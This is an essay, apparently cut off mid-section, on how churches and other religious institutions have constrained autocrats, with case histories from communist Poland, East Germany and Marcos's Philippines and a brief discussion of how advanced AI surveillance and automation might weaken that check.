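# Religious institutions as checks on autocrats, and what advanced AI would change

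## What makes a religious institution independent of a ruler

Religious institutions (churches, mosques, monastic orders and the bodies that govern them) have often been the largest organizations in a dictatorship that the dictator did not run. Several twentieth-century regimes banned opposition parties, took over the trade unions and censored the press, yet left a church with its own clergy, buildings and weekly gatherings. In communist Poland and East Germany, dissidents met in churches, and in the Philippines in 1986, the Catholic hierarchy helped bring out the crowds that ended Ferdinand Marcos's rule. Advanced artificial intelligence could change both how closely a ruler can watch a church and how much the ruler needs the people in it.

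Scholars have asked since the beginning of the academic study of authoritarianism why a ruler strong enough to crush the unions would tolerate a church. The political scientist Juan Linz introduced the term "authoritarian" for a type of regime with Francisco Franco's Spain in mind. Spain was repressive and undemocratic, but it differed from the totalitarian states of the interwar years, in large part because of the Catholic Church. In 1975 Linz defined authoritarian regimes as systems with, among other features, "limited, not responsible, political pluralism", meaning that some groups besides the ruler's own keep a say but don't answer to voters. As Nathan Brown recounts in *Authoritarianism and religion come around again*, the Spanish Church had representatives in official bodies, a role in education and control of its internal affairs. It also had its own social teachings, which spared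 Franco the need for an elaborate official ideology.

One explanation, which political scientists call functionalist, is that rulers keep a church because it is useful to them. Samer Anabtawi, who has written a book on the subject with Brown and two others, objects in *Are There Limits On Autocratic Power?*, an episode of the podcast UCL Uncovering Politics, that this often infers a ruler's intentions from benefits that came later. Many institutions are older than the regimes they now exist under, and a ruler who benefited from one did not necessarily want it there. Franco, for example, inherited the Catholic Church, along with a population that belonged to it.

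### Autonomy, its sources and its uses

Autonomy, for a religious institution, is the ability to choose its leaders, fund itself and speak without the ruler's permission. The Religious Freedom Institute (2022), an American advocacy group, includes control over doctrine and worship as well. Autonomy comes in degrees: a church may pick its own bishops and still depend on the state for their salaries. It has three main sources:

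- Independent money: donations, property or foreign aid that the ruler does not hand out and cannot easily stop.
- Superiors abroad: religious authorities outside the country, such as the pope, who appoint, discipline or speak for clergy inside it.
- Committed believers: members who will bear costs for their faith, as distinct from people who belong only in name.

An opposition can get four things from a church like this: shelter, news, moral standing and numbers. Shelter is the most concrete. People the regime persecutes can use the church's buildings, staff, legal status and supplies. Legal status matters because a group without it needs individual members to sign the lease and open the bank account, and it cannot hide their names from the police. The law professor Katerina Linos takes this point from the book she reviews in *Organizational Rights in Times of Crisis*. A church also carries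 news, through sermons, newsletters and clergy who know one another, to people who otherwise have only the censored press. Because it has moral standing, a bishop's condemnation may reach people who would shrug at the same words from a politician. Finally, worship already brings large groups together at a known place and time, which is the hardest part of starting a demonstration where demonstrations are illegal.

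### Rights with a group behind them

In *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020), the book Linos reviews, the American law professors Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg give the most developed theory of why religious groups in particular can hold out against governments. In *Our Theory on How Rights Matter in a Nutshell*, they begin with a doubt that goes back to James Madison, who described written rights as "parchment barriers". A government has a near-monopoly on force, so it could ignore any constitutional clause that gets in its way.

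Chilton and Versteeg argue that governments hold back from violating rights when doing so would hurt them politically, through protests, lost votes, lawsuits or civil disobedience. Citizens who want to apply this pressure face two problems. The first, which Chilton and Versteeg call the coordination problem, is agreeing that the government has crossed a line. This is hard when, for example, half of them think that free speech covers insults to religion and half do not. The second, the collective action problem, is getting enough people to act together when each would be safer at home and none can be sure that the others will join in.

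A standing organization can persuade its members that the government has crossed a line, and it can assure nervous protesters that others will join them. Some rights have such an organization behind them because people exercise them through one. Chilton and Versteeg call these organizational rights, and their examples are the right to unionize, the right to form political parties and freedom of religion. Although people don't found churches to defend the constitution, a church has a reason to resist when a government interferes with worship, and some means of doing so. The constitution also protects it directly as a religious body.

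Free speech is different because a person can speak without joining anything. Groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union defend it, but they depend on people who care about the right for its own sake. Linos contrasts a donor to an advocacy group, who gets a thank-you note, with a churchgoer, who gets regular company and often material help.

The theory does not require democracy or independent courts. Many modern autocrats hold elections and use constitutions to tilt the rules in their favor, so they want people to see them obeying the constitution, and a well-organized group can exploit that.

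Chilton and Versteeg first tested the idea on six political rights in 186 countries, in *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (2016). Their book extended the test to eight rights in 194 countries between 1946 and 2016. Arthur Dyevre's review of the book, *Empirical Constitutional Studies* (2023), describes the method. For each right, Chilton and Versteeg compared countries that had it in their constitutions with countries that did not, and then compared violations before and after a country adopted it. Their most demanding test compared each adopting country with a control group over eleven years. If respect for rights was rising everywhere, for example because of international pressure, it would rise in the control group too, so the trend would not be mistaken for an effect of the new clause. They measured violations mainly from the annual reports of the US State Department and Amnesty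 International, and added a survey of 200 constitutional experts and case studies in five countries.

Constitutional protection of the three organizational rights was associated with greater respect for those rights in practice. The same was not true of free speech, freedom of movement, the ban on torture, or the rights to education and healthcare. Two survey experiments suggested one reason. Chilton and Versteeg told people in Turkey that a ban on Wikipedia violated their constitution's free speech clause, and told Americans that torturing terrorism suspects violated the Bill of Rights. Support for the measures barely changed.

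The book's chapter *Freedom of Religion* reports that constitutional protection is systematically associated with more respect for religious freedom. In Russia, its case study, religious groups used the constitution to soften the worst effects of measures that threatened their rights. The theory predicts little more than that. Chilton and Versteeg compare constitutional rights to speed bumps rather than to the ropes that tied Ulysses to the mast, a common image in constitutional law. In their view, an organized group can use a right to slow a government down, but a government set on repression will eventually get its way. Delay can still be worth a good deal because, as Linos notes, a project that loses momentum sometimes never regains it.

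### How far the evidence goes

Dyevre considers the evidence the strongest so far on whether constitutional rights work, but its weak point is causation, because it is observational and nobody can assign constitutions at random. Countries differ in ways that researchers do not measure, and those differences may affect both which rights a country writes down and which rights it respects. This problem could easily affect findings about religious freedom. A country with a powerful church may adopt a religious freedom clause because the church demanded it, and may leave the church alone because the church is powerful, even if the clause has no effect. The working-paper version of *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* tried to address this by estimating how likely each country was to adopt a given right and comparing countries with similar odds. Dyevre notes that such matching methods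 rest on heroic assumptions, which Chilton and Versteeg concede.

The Russian case is ambiguous in the same way. According to Linos's account of the book, the Russian Orthodox Church went for years without needing to assert its rights because it was too powerful for Vladimir Putin to challenge. This is good evidence that organizations matter, but it does little to show that legal clauses do.

In *What do Constitutions say about religious freedom?*, Petri and Fox (2023) use a dataset of 176 constitutions from 1990 to 2022 and come close to contradicting Chilton and Versteeg's finding on religion. More than 90% of countries now guarantee freedom of religion or conscience, but the guarantee is a poor predictor of religious discrimination by governments or private groups. Petri and Fox conclude that it is often window dressing. The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Now that nearly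 every country has the clause, few countries without it remain for comparison, whereas Chilton and Versteeg's data go back to 1946 and follow countries as they adopt it. Discrimination also falls mostly on minorities, and a government can respect a large church while harassing a small one. Still, the church itself is probably a better guide than the constitution to whether it can resist a dictator.

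Linos mostly accepts the theory but thinks it puts too much weight on material benefits. Religious organizations also offer belonging, purpose and the promise of an afterlife. Under a dictatorship, members who fear for their souls may stay even when attending means losing their jobs, while those who come for food parcels would have every reason to leave. (This is an inference from Linos's criticism, not a claim she makes.) She also draws attention to an organization's age. In one of the book's case studies, newly formed protest groups could not hold back a government that had begun to suppress dissent, and long-established organizations generally do better.

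She then tested the theory on the COVID-19 pandemic by comparing religion with education, since people usually worship and study in groups and governments restricted both. At the peak in April 2020, 166 countries had closed their schools nationwide, affecting more than 1.6 billion learners, and parents hardly organized against the closures. Religious groups lobbied, protested and sued, sometimes with success. Most American states exempted them from some distancing rules, and in Israel the political weight of ultra-Orthodox leaders helped to defeat a plan for local lockdowns. Religious groups resisted more than parents did, even though there was ample evidence that services spread the virus and some evidence that schools did not spread it much. Linos grants that governments were restricting rights of every kind at the time and that it was too early for a verdict. Her clearest examples of success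 also come from countries with competitive elections and working courts, so the comparison gives more support to the idea that believers organize more readily than parents than to the idea that a dictator would give in to them.

A church that can protect itself does not necessarily protect anyone else. In a later paper, *The Problem of Constitutional Rights Inflation*, Chilton and Versteeg (2025) found that countries with more rights in their constitutions tend to have worse human rights records. In a sample of 96 new constitutions, the quarter with the most rights later scored about a third of a standard deviation lower than the rest. They could not establish cause here either. Their explanation is that a long list lets a ruler use one right to justify limiting another. Their example is again Russia, where freedom of religion became one of the justifications for restricting free speech and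 gender equality.

### Religious bodies inside the state

The constitutional studies treat religious groups as outsiders pushing back against the state, but in many countries the main religious body is part of the state. *Autocrats Can't Always Get What They Want* (Brown, Schaaf and colleagues, 2024) examines official religious establishments in Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Germany under authoritarian rule, alongside courts and parliaments elsewhere. It distinguishes internal autonomy, which is control over staff, budgets and procedures, from mission autonomy, which is the capacity to pursue goals the institution has set for itself. Religious bodies that controlled their internal affairs and had links to a pious public were much better able to set and pursue their own goals.

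Brown's favorite example is Al-Azhar, the tenth-century mosque and university in Cairo. By his estimate, its primary schools educate about 10% of Egyptians, so a president who offends it also offends many former pupils. When the Egyptian president called for changes to family law in a televised speech, Al-Azhar's leader, sitting in the audience, shook his head. "You're wearing me out," the president told him. *Can Autocrats Always Get What They Want?* (2024) argues that Al-Azhar has never threatened the regime, and that rulers have influenced and reshaped it but could not do so just as they pleased.

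A ruler can take away an institution's independence, as happened to Egypt's constitutional court. The court had become fairly independent and kept issuing inconvenient rulings until the regime changed the appointment procedures and installed loyalists. Unlike the court, a religious body may have an outside authority that names its leaders and a congregation that would object to losing them. These allies match fairly well the sources of autonomy that Brown and Anabtawi identify, which include discretion over budgets, supporters in society and constituencies abroad. Anabtawi cautions that an institution may be able to act alone and choose not to.

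### Two questions about advanced AI

Advanced AI means AI that can do most of the work people now do, including analyzing surveillance data and, with robots, policing. Scholars have written little about how it would affect religious institutions' ability to check rulers, and most of what anyone can say is inferred from cases in which rulers depended on human informers, soldiers and workers.

Whether a religious institution survives as an autonomous body is a separate question from whether its pressure still works. A ruler with tireless AI analysts could trace donations, read messages between clergy and their superiors abroad, and record who comes to worship, so each source of autonomy needs to be examined separately. As for pressure, in Chilton and Versteeg's theory a government respects a right because violating it would harm its own interests, and large crowds make governments wary. But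 a crowd threatens a ruler largely because the people in it also do the country's work, and because the soldiers facing them may refuse to shoot. If machines did the work and the policing, a church could keep its bishops, its money and its congregation and bring a million people into the square, and the ruler might still have no need to respond.

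## How churches sheltered an opposition in Poland and East Germany

In June 1976 Polish workers struck and rioted over a rise in food prices, and courts sentenced some of them to years in prison. That September a group of intellectuals founded the Workers' Defense Committee (KOR, from its Polish initials) to find lawyers for the prisoners and money for their families. KOR worked openly but had no legal status or premises, while the Catholic Church had thousands of buildings.

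In May 1977 Stanisław Pyjas, a student who had worked with KOR, died in Kraków, and his friends blamed the secret police. A chronicle by Gowan (1977) lists what happened next. Police arrested eight people from Lublin on the train to the memorial ceremonies. But in Wrocław a thousand people heard a student committee's declaration after a memorial Mass in the cathedral, and in Warsaw a large crowd gathered outside St. Martin's church for another memorial Mass.

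### The hunger strike at St. Martin's

Four days later KOR used St. Martin's for a public hunger strike. Czesław Chomicki, one of the imprisoned workers, was serving nine years for allegedly wrecking the party headquarters in Radom. He had been refusing food since February, a hundred hours at a time so that the prison would not force-feed him. *Akcja społecznie użyteczna. Pierwszy publiczny protest głodowy w PRL* (Kuta 2022) describes how people around KOR decided to fast in solidarity. Polish political prisoners had gone on hunger strike before, but nobody outside prison had done so in public. The KOR group chose a church because they thought the police would not dare to enter.

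At ten to eight on the evening of May 24, one of the strikers told the rector, Bronisław Dembowski, that six people were starting a hunger strike that day. Dembowski replied that he would rather they did it somewhere else, but he recognized their right to express their opinion this way. The strikers stayed a week, and eight more people joined them, including Chomicki's wife and sister. Not all of them were believers. They spent their days in a side chapel or in the garden of the convent next door, and slept in the sacristy, which had a toilet and a washbasin.

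The police knew all about the hunger strike. They photographed the strikers through a telephoto lens from the window of a nearby nursery, and by May 27 they had a report that named the participants and described the rooms. Officers visited Dembowski every day and pressed his superiors to evict the strikers, and a Warsaw newspaper accused the strikers of playing by the rules of terrorists, but Dembowski and his superiors did not give way. Supporters crowded into the church with flowers and foreign media reported the fast, so a raid would have drawn wide attention. The strikers were not hiding, so better surveillance would probably not have helped the police much.

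On July 19 the government announced an amnesty that freed the last jailed workers and the arrested KOR members, according to *19 lipca 1977 r*, a page by the Institute of National Remembrance (IPN), which keeps Poland's communist-era police files. Bohdan Cywiński, one of the strikers, was later careful about claiming credit. He thought publicity had made the affair too embarrassing for the party, but he pointed out that the bishops had taken a public stand on the workers' treatment at almost the same time.

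Other groups copied the method. In October 1979, fifteen people fasted for a week in Warsaw's Holy Cross Church on behalf of prisoners in Czechoslovakia and Poland (Majchrzak, *Solidarity members with Czechs and Slovaks*). The longest such protest, at a parish in the Kraków district of Bieżanów in 1985, lasted 194 days and involved 387 people (Litwińska and Szczypta-Szczęch, *194 dni, 387 osób*, 2020).

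### The strikes of 1980

In August 1980 strikes spread from the Lenin Shipyard in Gdańsk along the Baltic coast, and the strikers demanded a union independent of the party. Priests said Mass in the occupied shipyard, but the strikers needed shelter from the Church less than KOR had, because they were occupying their own workplaces. They wanted the bishops' public support, while the government wanted the bishops to calm the strikers.

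On August 17, 1980, Cardinal Stefan Wyszyński, who led the Polish Church as primate, called on the authorities to take the strikers' views seriously, and from August 23 he had an envoy in Gdańsk, according to Przystanek Historia's *Prymas Wyszyński prekursor Solidarności*. On August 25 the party leader, Edward Gierek, asked him for advice and help. The next day Wyszyński preached a sermon that criticized the authorities but appealed for calm, and it disappointed many strikers, as Łatka explains in *Kościół katolicki a Solidarność 1980–1981*. State television showed the sermon, which a news report of the time in the New Zealand archive Papers Past called unprecedented in 36 years of communist rule. The report described the coverage as full, but Grajewski writes in *Solidarny Jan Paweł II wobec Solidarności w latach 1980–1981* that the broadcast left parts out.

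Grajewski attributes Wyszyński's caution to his fear of the outside intervention Gierek had warned him about, his unease at the size of the wage demands, and his distrust of KOR, some of whose members belonged to what people called the secular left. Yet on August 27, one day after the sermon, the bishops' main council backed the protest and encouraged the strikers to form independent unions, which it could not have done without his approval. He later said that he was primate of all Poland, not only of the shipyard workers (quoted in Łatka 2020, *Kardynał Stefan Wyszyński wobec Solidarności*).

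The government agreed to allow the union, Solidarity, at the end of the month. It had stronger reasons to do so than anything the bishops had said: the economy was in crisis, the country needed new loans from Western banks, the party was divided, and its leaders remembered what had happened when the party used force against strikers in 1970. Solidarity soon had some ten million members. It also had its own offices, newsletters and legal status, so for sixteen months Poland's opposition had little need of the Church's.

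### Martial law

On the night of December 12, 1981, General Wojciech Jaruzelski's government declared martial law and began interning about 6,600 union and political activists. Solidarity lost its offices and legal status, but the parishes stayed open. Within four days the new primate, Józef Glemp, set up a committee to help prisoners and their families, and in the following months bishops created similar committees in 23 dioceses, according to Wilczok (2022), *Komisja Charytatywna Episkopatu Polski w stanie wojennym jako główny pośrednik*.

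The best record of how such a committee worked comes from Wrocław. Skotnicka-Palka's *Wbrew systemowi. Geneza Arcybiskupiego Komitetu Charytatywnego we Wrocławiu* draws on the committee's archive of more than 5,000 documents. Archbishop Henryk Gulbinowicz forbade his priests to sign declarations of loyalty and told them to compile lists of internees. Two groups of volunteers, one of architects and one of mathematicians, were already compiling such lists at the student chaplaincies where they met. In February 1982 they got two unheated rooms in a church building, and a month later the archbishop gave their committee its name. He told them to do what they liked and, if anyone asked, to say that he had ordered it.

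More than a hundred people worked for the committee over time. They learned who was in prison from families, workmates, smuggled notes, and the priests and doctors who visited the camps, and they checked the names with parishes. The main card index eventually covered 3,184 people from the archdiocese, with notes on their children, illnesses and need for money. The committee estimated that its help reached about 70% of those affected in the city. It also got help into the camps. Maja Komorowska, an actress on the primate's committee, brought a permit signed by General Czesław Kiszczak, the interior minister. The permit probably covered only her own committee, but the Wrocław volunteers used it to drive into the camp at Kamienna Góra, and by June they had organized 24 such trips.

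Another index recorded the charges, witnesses and verdicts in trials, along with the names of judges and prosecutors. Copies went to the archbishop, a Helsinki human rights committee and Amnesty International. The volunteers abandoned an index that sorted victims by workplace because their contacts in the factories feared the police would get hold of it. Unlike the hunger strike, relief work therefore depended on secrecy, and good surveillance could have damaged it much more easily.

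The government had its own reasons to tolerate church charity. It had abolished the Church's relief organization in 1950, but by 1981 the shops were short of food and medicine, and Western donors trusted the Church more than they trusted the state. Three weeks before martial law, the customs office waived duty on aid sent to the bishops' charity commission. The amount that arrived in 1982 is uncertain, since one of the commission's tallies gives 260,000 tonnes and another about 180,000. Even the lower figure would have made it awkward for the government to close the commission.

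### Masses, lectures and a murder

Jerzy Popiełuszko, a young Warsaw priest who had become chaplain to the city's steelworkers in 1980, did similar work from his parish. A witness interviewed for IPN remembered a map of Poland in his rooms, marked with the places where the government was holding people, and a storeroom of food for families with no other income. Gołębiewski writes in *Był z prześladowanymi* (2025) that Popiełuszko helped anyone in need as well as Solidarity's activists. But he became famous for his monthly Masses for the Homeland, where thousands came to hear sermons that no newspaper could print.

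On October 19, 1984, secret police officers kidnapped the priest Jerzy Popiełuszko, beat him and threw him into a reservoir on the Vistula. The public reaction was so strong that the government put the killers on trial. The government was less tolerant of people who organized outside a parish. The IPN archive entry *Korespondencja dot. Janiny Trojanowskiej* records that after the murder a group in Szczecin formed a citizens' committee to defend the rule of law. The provincial authorities dissolved it, and three of its members went to jail.

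Popiełuszko's death shows how unevenly churches protected people. The police would not storm a full church, but they could catch a priest on the road at night. Three more politically active priests died violently or in suspicious circumstances in 1989, after the government started negotiating with Solidarity. Hlebowicz, in *From Pilgrimage to Pilgrimage*, thinks that many signs point to the secret police and that the aim may have been to frighten other clergy.

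Churches also gave the opposition somewhere to talk. At Bieżanów in 1985, the hunger strikers' supporters could hear lectures on the "blank spots" in official history and watch patriotic poetry performances, while police photographed everyone who went in or out (IPN, *Odsłonięcie tablicy pamięci w 40. rocznicę protestu głodowego w Bieżanowie*). St. Bridget's in Gdańsk hosted regular meetings between Solidarity's leader, Lech Wałęsa, and his advisers, and Adam Michnik, a KOR veteran, often spoke in the square outside. In August 1988, the interior ministry was still complaining about discussions and lecture series on church premises and about bishops who did nothing effective to stop them.

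### The Polish bishops as go-between

Hlebowicz rejects two myths about the Polish Church that are still popular. One is that it supported Solidarity unconditionally. The other is that it propped up communism by talking to the government, and then eased party officials' exit from power. Glemp's record is hard to fit into either.

In September 1983 Glemp said "we must abandon the word 'Solidarity'". He thought the union had failed and wanted to replace it with something under the bishops' patronage. Yet that month he also defended Wałęsa in a sermon to about 100,000 farmers, according to a report in Papers Past. Two years later some 165,000 people came to Poland's holiest shrine, many with Solidarity banners, and he did not mention the union, the Los Angeles Times reported in *The World* (1985).

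Four KOR leaders turned down a deal, negotiated under church auspices, that would have released them in return for political silence. They stayed in jail until an amnesty freed them after thirty months. The Nation's *Polska Amnestia* (1984) called the amnesty a victory for them.

The bishops changed their policy only after the pope intervened. In June 1987 John Paul II told a huge crowd in Gdańsk that there could be no program of struggle beyond Solidarity's, and from then on, Hlebowicz argues, the bishops treated the union as a party to any settlement. Glemp repeatedly declined Jaruzelski's offers to take part in reforms that excluded Solidarity. After a wave of strikes in 1988, the government and the opposition began talks on August 31, and clergy attended all the important ones. Their presence protected Solidarity's negotiators against radicals who might accuse them of selling out, and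 the Communist Party wanted the Church to guarantee any agreement.

At Poland's round-table talks in early 1989, the government and the opposition agreed to hold partly free elections. Bishop Tadeusz Gocłowski, who attended, recalled that he and his colleague spoke only when somebody misstated what the two sides had agreed. Hlebowicz thinks this account is too modest, because the Church was also pursuing its own interests. In May parliament passed three laws that gave the Church legal personality, a basis for recovering property, and the right to run radio stations and printing houses. The government believed that in return the Church would stay neutral in the election.

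During Poland's 1989 election campaign, priests announced the formation of Solidarity's election committees at Mass, lent them halls and notice boards, and helped collect signatures and money. The secret police estimated that the opposition was campaigning in about 70% of the religious buildings in and around Warsaw. Solidarity won almost every seat it could contest, and several Communist Party leaders blamed the Church. But would-be candidates whom the local priest disliked often did not get onto Solidarity's list.

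### The East German bargain

The Protestant churches of East Germany were in a much weaker position. Their membership had fallen by more than half since the war, and in 1969, under government pressure, they had separated from the West German church organization. In 1971 their leaders adopted a formula associated with Bishop Albrecht Schönherr, which said they wanted to be a church in socialism, not alongside it or against it. Ramet, in *Protestantism in East Germany, 1949-1989*, reads this as a pledge of loyalty that implied the state should give something in return. Some clergy feared the formula was a sellout.

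Five years later a pastor, Oskar Brüsewitz, burned himself to death in public under a banner that condemned the repression of schoolchildren. The government called him deluded, but it worried about protests and its reputation abroad. On March 6, 1978, Schönherr met the party leader, Erich Honecker. The churches won permission to build in the new "socialist cities", some access to television and radio, pensions for older clergy, and pastoral care in prisons. Honecker got calmer relations with the churches and, later, their cooperation in celebrating Martin Luther's 500th birthday.

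Mirescu (2015), in *A Curious Case of Cooperation and Coexistence*, writes that the churches also agreed to stop all political criticism. If they did, they kept the promise for about three months. The government was about to introduce military training in schools, and by June the church federation was warning that the training would teach children to hate. In September a synod demanded "peace education" instead.

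The church privilege most useful to dissidents was an exemption from registering gatherings in advance. Citizens had to register all other "large" gatherings, and officials applied this rule to regular meetings of as few as half a dozen people. From late 1981, small peace groups formed in the larger cities, and Ramet estimates that perhaps 95% of them were linked to a church. By 1983 they had between 2,000 and 5,000 activists. Some 30 to 50% of the members were not Christians, and some disliked the church in general. When a group of punks asked a Berlin parish for a room to start a club, the parish refused, so a peace group that already met there let them join.

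Mirescu calls such places free spaces, meaning that people could organize there outside the party's structures. In his account, they were a by-product of a relationship that both church and state needed. The churches depended on the state for building permits and much else, while the state wanted legitimacy, a better image abroad, and someone who could talk to its critics when trouble broke out.

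This gave the bishops a reason to keep the groups they hosted quiet. They warned the groups of risks, advised them on how to address the government, and softened their statements in the interest of public order. Officers of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, even proposed using church leaders to steer the peace movement away from public view. Ulrike Poppe, who founded one of the groups, thought they were safest under the church's protection but recalled that they sometimes feared its paternalism. In 1987 discontented pastors and lay people organized a "Church Congress from Below" against a leadership they considered too submissive. They could legally hold it only on church premises. The bishop of Berlin-Brandenburg gave them rooms, and about 1,200 people came.

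### The raid on the Environmental Library

One of the more active groups ran an Environmental Library at the Zion Church in East Berlin, where it published an uncensored journal. On November 25, 1987, security police raided the library, took the copying machines and arrested 21 people. According to Ramet, the police had not searched church premises since the 1950s. Protests followed across the country, including one from Bishop Werner Leich, who chaired the church federation. Mirescu argues that raids like this one backfired because they won the churches public sympathy and made the government more dependent on them as a channel to the opposition.

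The government was still losing patience. Early in 1988 a member of the Politburo reportedly told Leich that churches could not be exempt from the law and that people were turning them into "tribunals, lawyers' offices, or prosecutors' offices". He complained that people at church offices answered the phone with "contact office" or "solidarity office". During 1988 the authorities censored the Berlin church newspaper fifteen times. When a pastor led about 200 people on a silent march against the censorship that October, police broke it up after 200 yards because nobody had registered it and the churches' exemption did not apply outside their buildings.

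The groups kept collecting evidence. After the local elections of May 7, 1989, they reported 2,659 confirmed votes against the official list in one Berlin district, whereas the government had announced 1,998 for all of East Berlin. Police beat the young people who protested outside St. Sophia's Church and arrested 120 of them, then released them after the church intervened.

In a report of June 1, 1989, the Stasi counted about 160 opposition groups, with some 2,500 people in all. About 600 of these held leading positions, and about 60 formed a "hard core" that included three pastors. Almost all the groups were embedded in the Protestant churches or used their equipment extensively. The Stasi listed 39 ecological groups, 39 concerned with the developing world, 35 peace circles and 10 human rights groups. It admitted that new groups were replacing those that had dissolved.

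The Stasi had reasons to slant this report. It blamed Western journalists and diplomats for inspiring the opposition, and it left sympathizers out of its count of 2,500. But that count is near the bottom of Ramet's range for 1983, so the number of committed activists had probably not grown much in six years. The churches kept the opposition alive, but it stayed small until the autumn of 1989.

### Leipzig, October 9

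The Nikolaikirche in Leipzig had held prayers for peace on Mondays since the early 1980s. By September 1989 people were marching from the church after the service, and anyone in the city who wanted to protest knew when and where to go.

On October 9 thousands of police, soldiers and factory militiamen were waiting, and people in the city feared a massacre like the one in Beijing that June. Six well-known residents, among them the conductor Kurt Masur, a theologian and three local party secretaries, wrote an appeal for calm and dialogue. Pastors read it in the churches, and loudspeakers broadcast it in the streets. Some 70,000 people marched. Helmut Hackenberg, the party official in charge that evening, could not get a clear order from Berlin and told the police to hold back unless the crowd attacked them, which it did not. A week later more than 120,000 people came, and on October 18 the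 Politburo replaced Honecker.

Mirescu credits the churches with channeling public anger peacefully. The prayer meetings gave protesters a time and place to gather and years of preaching about nonviolence, and a calm crowd gave commanders no excuse to shoot. But the crowd's size, the split among local officials and the silence from Berlin also made a peaceful outcome more likely, and no one can say how the police would have treated a crowd of only 5,000 chanting the same slogans.

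### What shelter needs

The Polish bishops bargained with the state constantly, so the contrast between a Polish church that confronted the state and an East German one that bargained with it is only partly right. Ramet (1998), in *Nihil Obstat*, notes that after 1980 the Polish government increasingly treated the church as a partner in policy. She also warns against imagining that all priests and pastors were heroes. Osa (1989), in *Resistance, Persistence, and Change*, compares the Polish Church to Mount Rushmore rather than Mount Everest because people had built its strength from the materials at hand.

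A church could do a good deal more with most of the population on its side. The Polish Church could run a national relief system, gather hundreds of thousands of people in a field and delay a settlement that excluded Solidarity. East German pastors could mostly offer rooms and duplicating machines, and intercede with the authorities after an arrest. That help still kept a network of groups going for most of a decade, so a church can shelter an opposition without having a majority behind it. Mirescu thinks weakness even helped, because the party could safely involve a shrinking church in its affairs.

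Shelter required someone in charge of a building who would not throw people out, and superiors who would not overrule him. It did not require believers or enthusiastic hosts. Dembowski, for example, would have preferred the hunger strikers to go elsewhere. Many clergy did not meet these requirements. In *Understanding an Authoritarian Regime*, Töpfer (2024) went through about 16,000 pages of Stasi files on East German religious leaders and found everything from resistance to cooperation. East Germany's small Catholic Church mostly kept out of politics, following a 1947 decree by the bishop of Berlin that banned his clergy from making political statements.

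Shelter also required a government that had something to lose by entering a church. In Warsaw, doing so would have embarrassed the government abroad in 1977 and put food shipments at risk in 1982. In East Berlin, it would have damaged a relationship that the party had spent years building. These political calculations could change, as they did on the night of the raid on the Environmental Library.

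Protected church spaces can also produce different politics. Mirescu's second case is Yugoslavia, where from the mid-1960s churches had more freedom than anywhere else in the communist world but no role in settling disputes. He argues that church spaces there nurtured nationalism instead of human rights campaigns because, in his view, churches gain a stake in peaceful reform when governments consult them but not when they are shut out. Two cases cannot establish this, particularly because each of Yugoslavia's main churches was identified with one nation in a multinational state, which might have led to nationalism under any policy.

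### How much the churches explain

The churches had sheltered dissidents for years without bringing down the regime, and several things had changed by the autumn of 1989. Ramet's claim that the vigils that autumn "ultimately brought the regime down" is therefore hard to accept as it stands.

Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, was the most important factor. Soviet tanks had crushed an uprising in East Germany in June 1953, but in 1989 Soviet troops stayed in their barracks. Gorbachev's reforms also gave critics a respectable example to cite. Ramet thinks the reforms were probably largely responsible for the church leaders' new boldness. In 1988 the East German government banned a church newspaper for reprinting an article from a Soviet one.

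Hungary opened its border with Austria that summer, and within weeks large numbers of East Germans had left for the West. Their departure embarrassed the government, deprived it of workers, and forced those who stayed to think about why they were staying. The economy was also failing. At the end of October, the head of the state planning commission told the Politburo that the country was close to insolvency.

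In December 1981, Poland had a powerful church, a Polish pope and a union of ten million people, but the government still shut the union down overnight. In 1989 the church was much the same and the union was weaker, yet the government gave way. The main differences were Moscow's attitude and eight more years of economic decline. Communist rule also collapsed in Czechoslovakia and Hungary, where, as Hlebowicz notes, movements of collaborating priests had weakened the Catholic Church.

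Communism would probably have fallen in both countries without the churches, but their effect is easier to see in how it fell and who was ready to take over. In Poland, the opposition that negotiated at the round table had survived martial law partly because parishes provided food parcels and halls. In East Germany, clergy chaired the round-table talks of December 1989, and four Protestant pastors joined the cabinet after the free elections of March 1990. One of them, Rainer Eppelmann, whom the Stasi had listed in June 1989 among the sixty hard-core members of the opposition, became minister of defense.

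## How the Philippine church helped bring down Marcos in 1986

Ferdinand Marcos, elected president of the Philippines in 1965, declared martial law in September 1972, citing a communist insurgency and Muslim separatism. He closed or took over the newspapers and broadcasters, and let only those owned by his relatives and friends reopen. The administrative council of the Catholic bishops' conference cautiously welcomed martial law, as Eleanor Dionisio, who works at a church research institute, recalls in the Inquirer's *Valentine’s Day gift from the bishops*. Church leaders had been wary of communism since the Second World War and at first showed Marcos goodwill. Jaime Sin, the archbishop of Manila, later called his own policy "critical collaboration", which meant working with the government while objecting to its abuses.

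### From collaboration to criticism

The army soon made collaboration harder. On August 24, 1974, soldiers raided the Sacred Heart Novitiate, a Jesuit training house on the edge of Manila, reportedly in search of the Communist Party's leader, Jose Maria Sison. They arrested a Jesuit priest, Jose Blanco, as a suspected rebel. The government was beginning to see church work among the poor as subversive, partly because communists had gained influence in some of the small lay groups that parishes relied on for this work, and a few priests and lay workers joined the underground.

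Most church critics of the government worked openly. Some set up Task Force Detainees, which monitored human rights abuses. The heads of the religious orders published a newsletter, *Signs of the Times*, which covered the first big strike to defy martial law. Its circulation grew from a handful to thousands before soldiers raided its offices in late 1976. After the government shut a church radio station in the southern province of Bukidnon, a Jesuit named Godofredo Alingal wrote the news on a blackboard for his parishioners. A gunman killed him in April 1981.

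The bishops moved more slowly. In July 1978 they discussed that April's parliamentary election and authorized a letter reporting "ample evidence of fraud and deceit" in many places. The CBCP (the bishops' conference) still publishes the letter. In February 1983 they condemned the torture and murder of people for their politics and the suppression of the media, according to The Press' *Bishops lash out at Marcos* (1983). They also condemned violence by the left. They were thus publicly criticizing Marcos six months before the murder that people usually treat as the turning point.

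On August 21, 1983, Benigno Aquino, Marcos's best-known rival, flew home from exile, and a gunman shot him dead at Manila airport. A fact-finding board implicated the armed forces chief, General Fabian Ver, but a court acquitted him in December 1985. Aquino's widow, Corazon, thought the murder made people willing to risk more. When her husband went on hunger strike in prison years earlier, his supporters held a Mass every day for forty days. She was grateful if two hundred people came, most of them relatives, close friends and nuns.

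### The election and the count

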